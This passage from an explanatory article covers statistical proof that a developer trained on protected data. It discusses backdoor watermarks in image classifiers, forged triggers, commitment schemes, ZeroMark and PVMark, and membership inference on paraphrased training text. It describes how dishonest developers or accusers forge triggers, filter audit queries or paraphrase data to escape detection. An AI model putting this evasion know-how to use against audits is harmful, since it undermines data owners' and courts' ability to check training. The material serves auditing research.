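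Researchers have studied such false claims mainly in disputes over stolen models. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and Zhang (2023) found that most schemes for proving model ownership protected against dishonest suspects but neglected dishonest accusers. An accuser could use adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. Some also work on models the accuser has never seen, so they can serve as false evidence against independently trained models.

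The accused can forge evidence as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, imagine a developer accused of training on a public dataset with a backdoor watermark, which he did. He first searches the dataset for the marked pictures. A standard detector was more than 99% accurate on CIFAR-10 for five of the six types of mark in the study, and 90% accurate for the sixth. He then trains a clean classifier on the remaining pictures, and a small generator to produce a new trigger that looks different from the owner's but has the same effect on both classifiers.

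The forged triggers made the suspect classifiers predict the target category for 87% to 100% of pictures. In one experiment, the original and forged triggers both had p-values of about 10⁻¹⁷³, while both had a p-value of 1 on classifiers trained without the marks. The developer can therefore show a judge a forged trigger that performs as well as the owner's and claim that the owner's trigger proves nothing.

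His trigger is weaker evidence than hers, though. He made it by studying the classifier, so its p-value doesn't measure how likely such a result is by chance. The owner's p-value avoids this problem if she drew her trigger at random before the classifier existed. But the judge needs a way to tell which trigger came first, and Li and colleagues say that dataset owners seldom keep a record of the date.

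### Committing to the key

They suggest that the owner register a hash of the mark before release, with a timestamping service or on a blockchain. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. The photographer can publish the hash without revealing the key. When she reveals the file years later, anyone can check that it matches.

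The file should contain everything she could otherwise change later: the coin tosses, the unpublished versions, the score, the significance level and the rule for combining results. It should also include a long random string. Without one, a developer who knew the other contents could try all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses and find the one that gives the published hash.

A timestamp shows when she fixed the key, but not that she chose it at random. *FIT-Print* (2025), a study of model ownership, describes a dishonest accuser who chooses test inputs that independent models will also pass and registers them early. The photographer could do the same by trying noise images on public classifiers and registering the labels they agree on. To rule this out, she can register the noise images and a secret string first, then calculate the labels from that string and a public random number drawn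 afterwards, such as a lottery result. She can't steer the labels because she registers before the draw, and nobody else can work them out without the secret string.

The judge also needs to know how many keys the data owner registered. If she registers 1,000 sets of ten noise-image keys and publishes no marked pictures, about four of the sets should still match a classifier that wasn't trained on her data at least twice. She could reveal one of those sets, with its genuine timestamp and a p-value of 0.43%, without disclosing the other 999.

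The developer should also commit to his model, which he could do by registering a hash of its weights before the photographer reveals anything. The judge could then run the test on those weights. Otherwise the developer could learn the key during the dispute, retrain the classifier without the mark and give the judge the new version. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found a similar gap in cryptographic methods for proving that a secret model has some property: a dishonest developer who sees the audit data first can prepare for it. Of the nine earlier works with formal guarantees that it examined, most either didn't state when the developer would see the audit data or assumed he had trained the model honestly.

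### Revealing the key

Even if the owner reveals the key only through her queries, the developer may record them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroMark*, point out that the usual test for a backdoor watermark sends the trigger itself to the suspect model. The developer can then filter out pictures that contain the trigger or remove its effect from the model. The owner may also need the same mark to test other developers' models.

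ZeroMark tests for the trigger without sending it. The owner starts with ordinary pictures and changes each one until it lies on the boundary of the target category. She then adds small random changes and watches the label to estimate the gradient there, the direction of pixel changes that moves the picture into the target category most quickly. If the classifier learned the trigger, that direction should partly resemble the trigger. She makes the comparison on her own computer, so the developer sees only the boundary pictures.

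The resemblance is small but measurable. For a simple square trigger on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity among the closest matches was 0.102 for the target category and 0.028 for the others. Across four types of watermark and two datasets, the p-values for classifiers trained on the marked data ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶⁷. For classifiers trained on clean data or on data with a different mark, they were 0.74 or higher.

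Guo and colleagues say they can show only by experiment, not by proof, that a developer can't recover the trigger from these queries. Their method also requires a mark with a fixed target category. It uses another t-test with a margin, so its p-value has the same weakness as the p-values of the backdoor watermarks.

A judge would still have to see the trigger or trust the owner's calculation. *PVMark* (2025) addresses this problem for watermarks in AI-written text. The party that runs the detector produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the detector correctly, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the key. A similar proof for a dataset test could show that the photographer calculated her p-value correctly, but not that she had drawn her key at random.

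She can also save part of the key for later by registering a separate hash for each group of 200 pairs and revealing one group in each dispute. With a win rate of 60%, a test at the 1% level has about 69% power with 200 pairs, compared with nearly 100% with all 1,000. Once she reveals a group, she shouldn't use it against models trained afterwards, because a developer could add the unpublished versions to the training data and cancel the difference.

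Noise-image keys have a further weakness. Customers have no reason to send noise, so a company can refuse such queries or answer them at random with almost no effect on its service. Huang and colleagues suggest disguising the queries in the coin-toss test, which are easier to disguise because they are ordinary photographs. A filter built without knowledge of the key can help a guilty developer escape detection but can't make an honest one look guilty.

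### Accuser, accused and judge

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, ask whether membership inference on a single text could serve as evidence in court. In their protocol, a prosecutor presents the text and a membership score from the suspect language model. The accused developer may have paraphrased the training data. The judge has to choose a cutoff for the score without seeing those data. Ertan, Böge and colleagues call a method robust if its score stays nearly the same when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

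To test this, they had language models paraphrase documents from five collections, including Wikipedia and research papers. Their program, SAGE, kept headings, citations and code unchanged. It made up to three attempts at paraphrasing the rest and preferred the one that best kept the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. A second version also removed names, numbers and dates. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each version of the text, then ran the attacks with the original wording.

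The table gives the range across the five collections for a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The best attack compares the suspect model's loss on the text with a reference model's loss.

| Text used in training | AUC, average of eight attacks | AUC, best attack | Texts caught by the best attack at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
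| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrased, without names, numbers or dates | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

When they trained all the model's weights instead, the attacks kept an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 despite the paraphrasing. They say the scores are still unreliable as evidence, because paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed cutoff unstable. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own for copyright auditing of language models.

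They also argue that the model still learns the content of the paraphrased text. Language models acting as judges gave its answers an average score of 52.8 after training on the paraphrased text, 49.5 after training on the original text, and 47.8 before any fine-tuning. Training on the original text added only 1.7 points, so the score is a poor measure of what the model learned from it.

The experiments mainly show a loss of power. A developer who paraphrases the training text can escape detection, much as one who regenerates pictures can escape the image tests. This doesn't make a positive result less reliable, because an honest developer is no more likely to fail the test when other developers paraphrase. An older and stronger objection to using a single-text score in court is that nobody can set a cutoff with a known false-positive rate for a text the owner picked. Ertan and colleagues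 mention that problem but don't measure it. They also leave out dataset inference and marks placed before publication, so their conclusion doesn't extend to the photographer's coin tosses.

They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without analysing the model's behaviour. But a developer required to disclose training data can leave items out or hand over an altered copy, and the judge may be unable to tell. A statistical test with a sound p-value could give a court a reason to demand the records, and to doubt them if the owner's pictures are missing.

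### Checking a claimed result

A reader who sees a claim that a developer trained on someone's data can ask these questions:

1. What does the null hypothesis describe? It may concern training, independence from a key, or only a difference between two groups of pictures.
2. Where does the probability come from? A random draw by the owner needs the fewest assumptions. Null models have to resemble the suspect, and held-out data have to resemble the owner's.
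3. Can the owner prove that she fixed the key, the unpublished versions and the cutoff before publication? How many keys did she register, and how did she draw them?
4. How many models, scores and settings did she try, including the ones that found nothing?
5. Will she use the same key on many models? If so, is the p-value below α′δ as well as α?
6. If the error rate comes from experiments, how many independent honest models did the researchers test? Were those models really honest, unlike the ones in the evaluation of data isotopes?
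7. How likely was it before the test that this developer had used the data, and is the result about as large as training would produce?
8. Could the data have reached the model through copies, quotations or another company's model?
9. If the test found nothing, how large an effect would it have detected?
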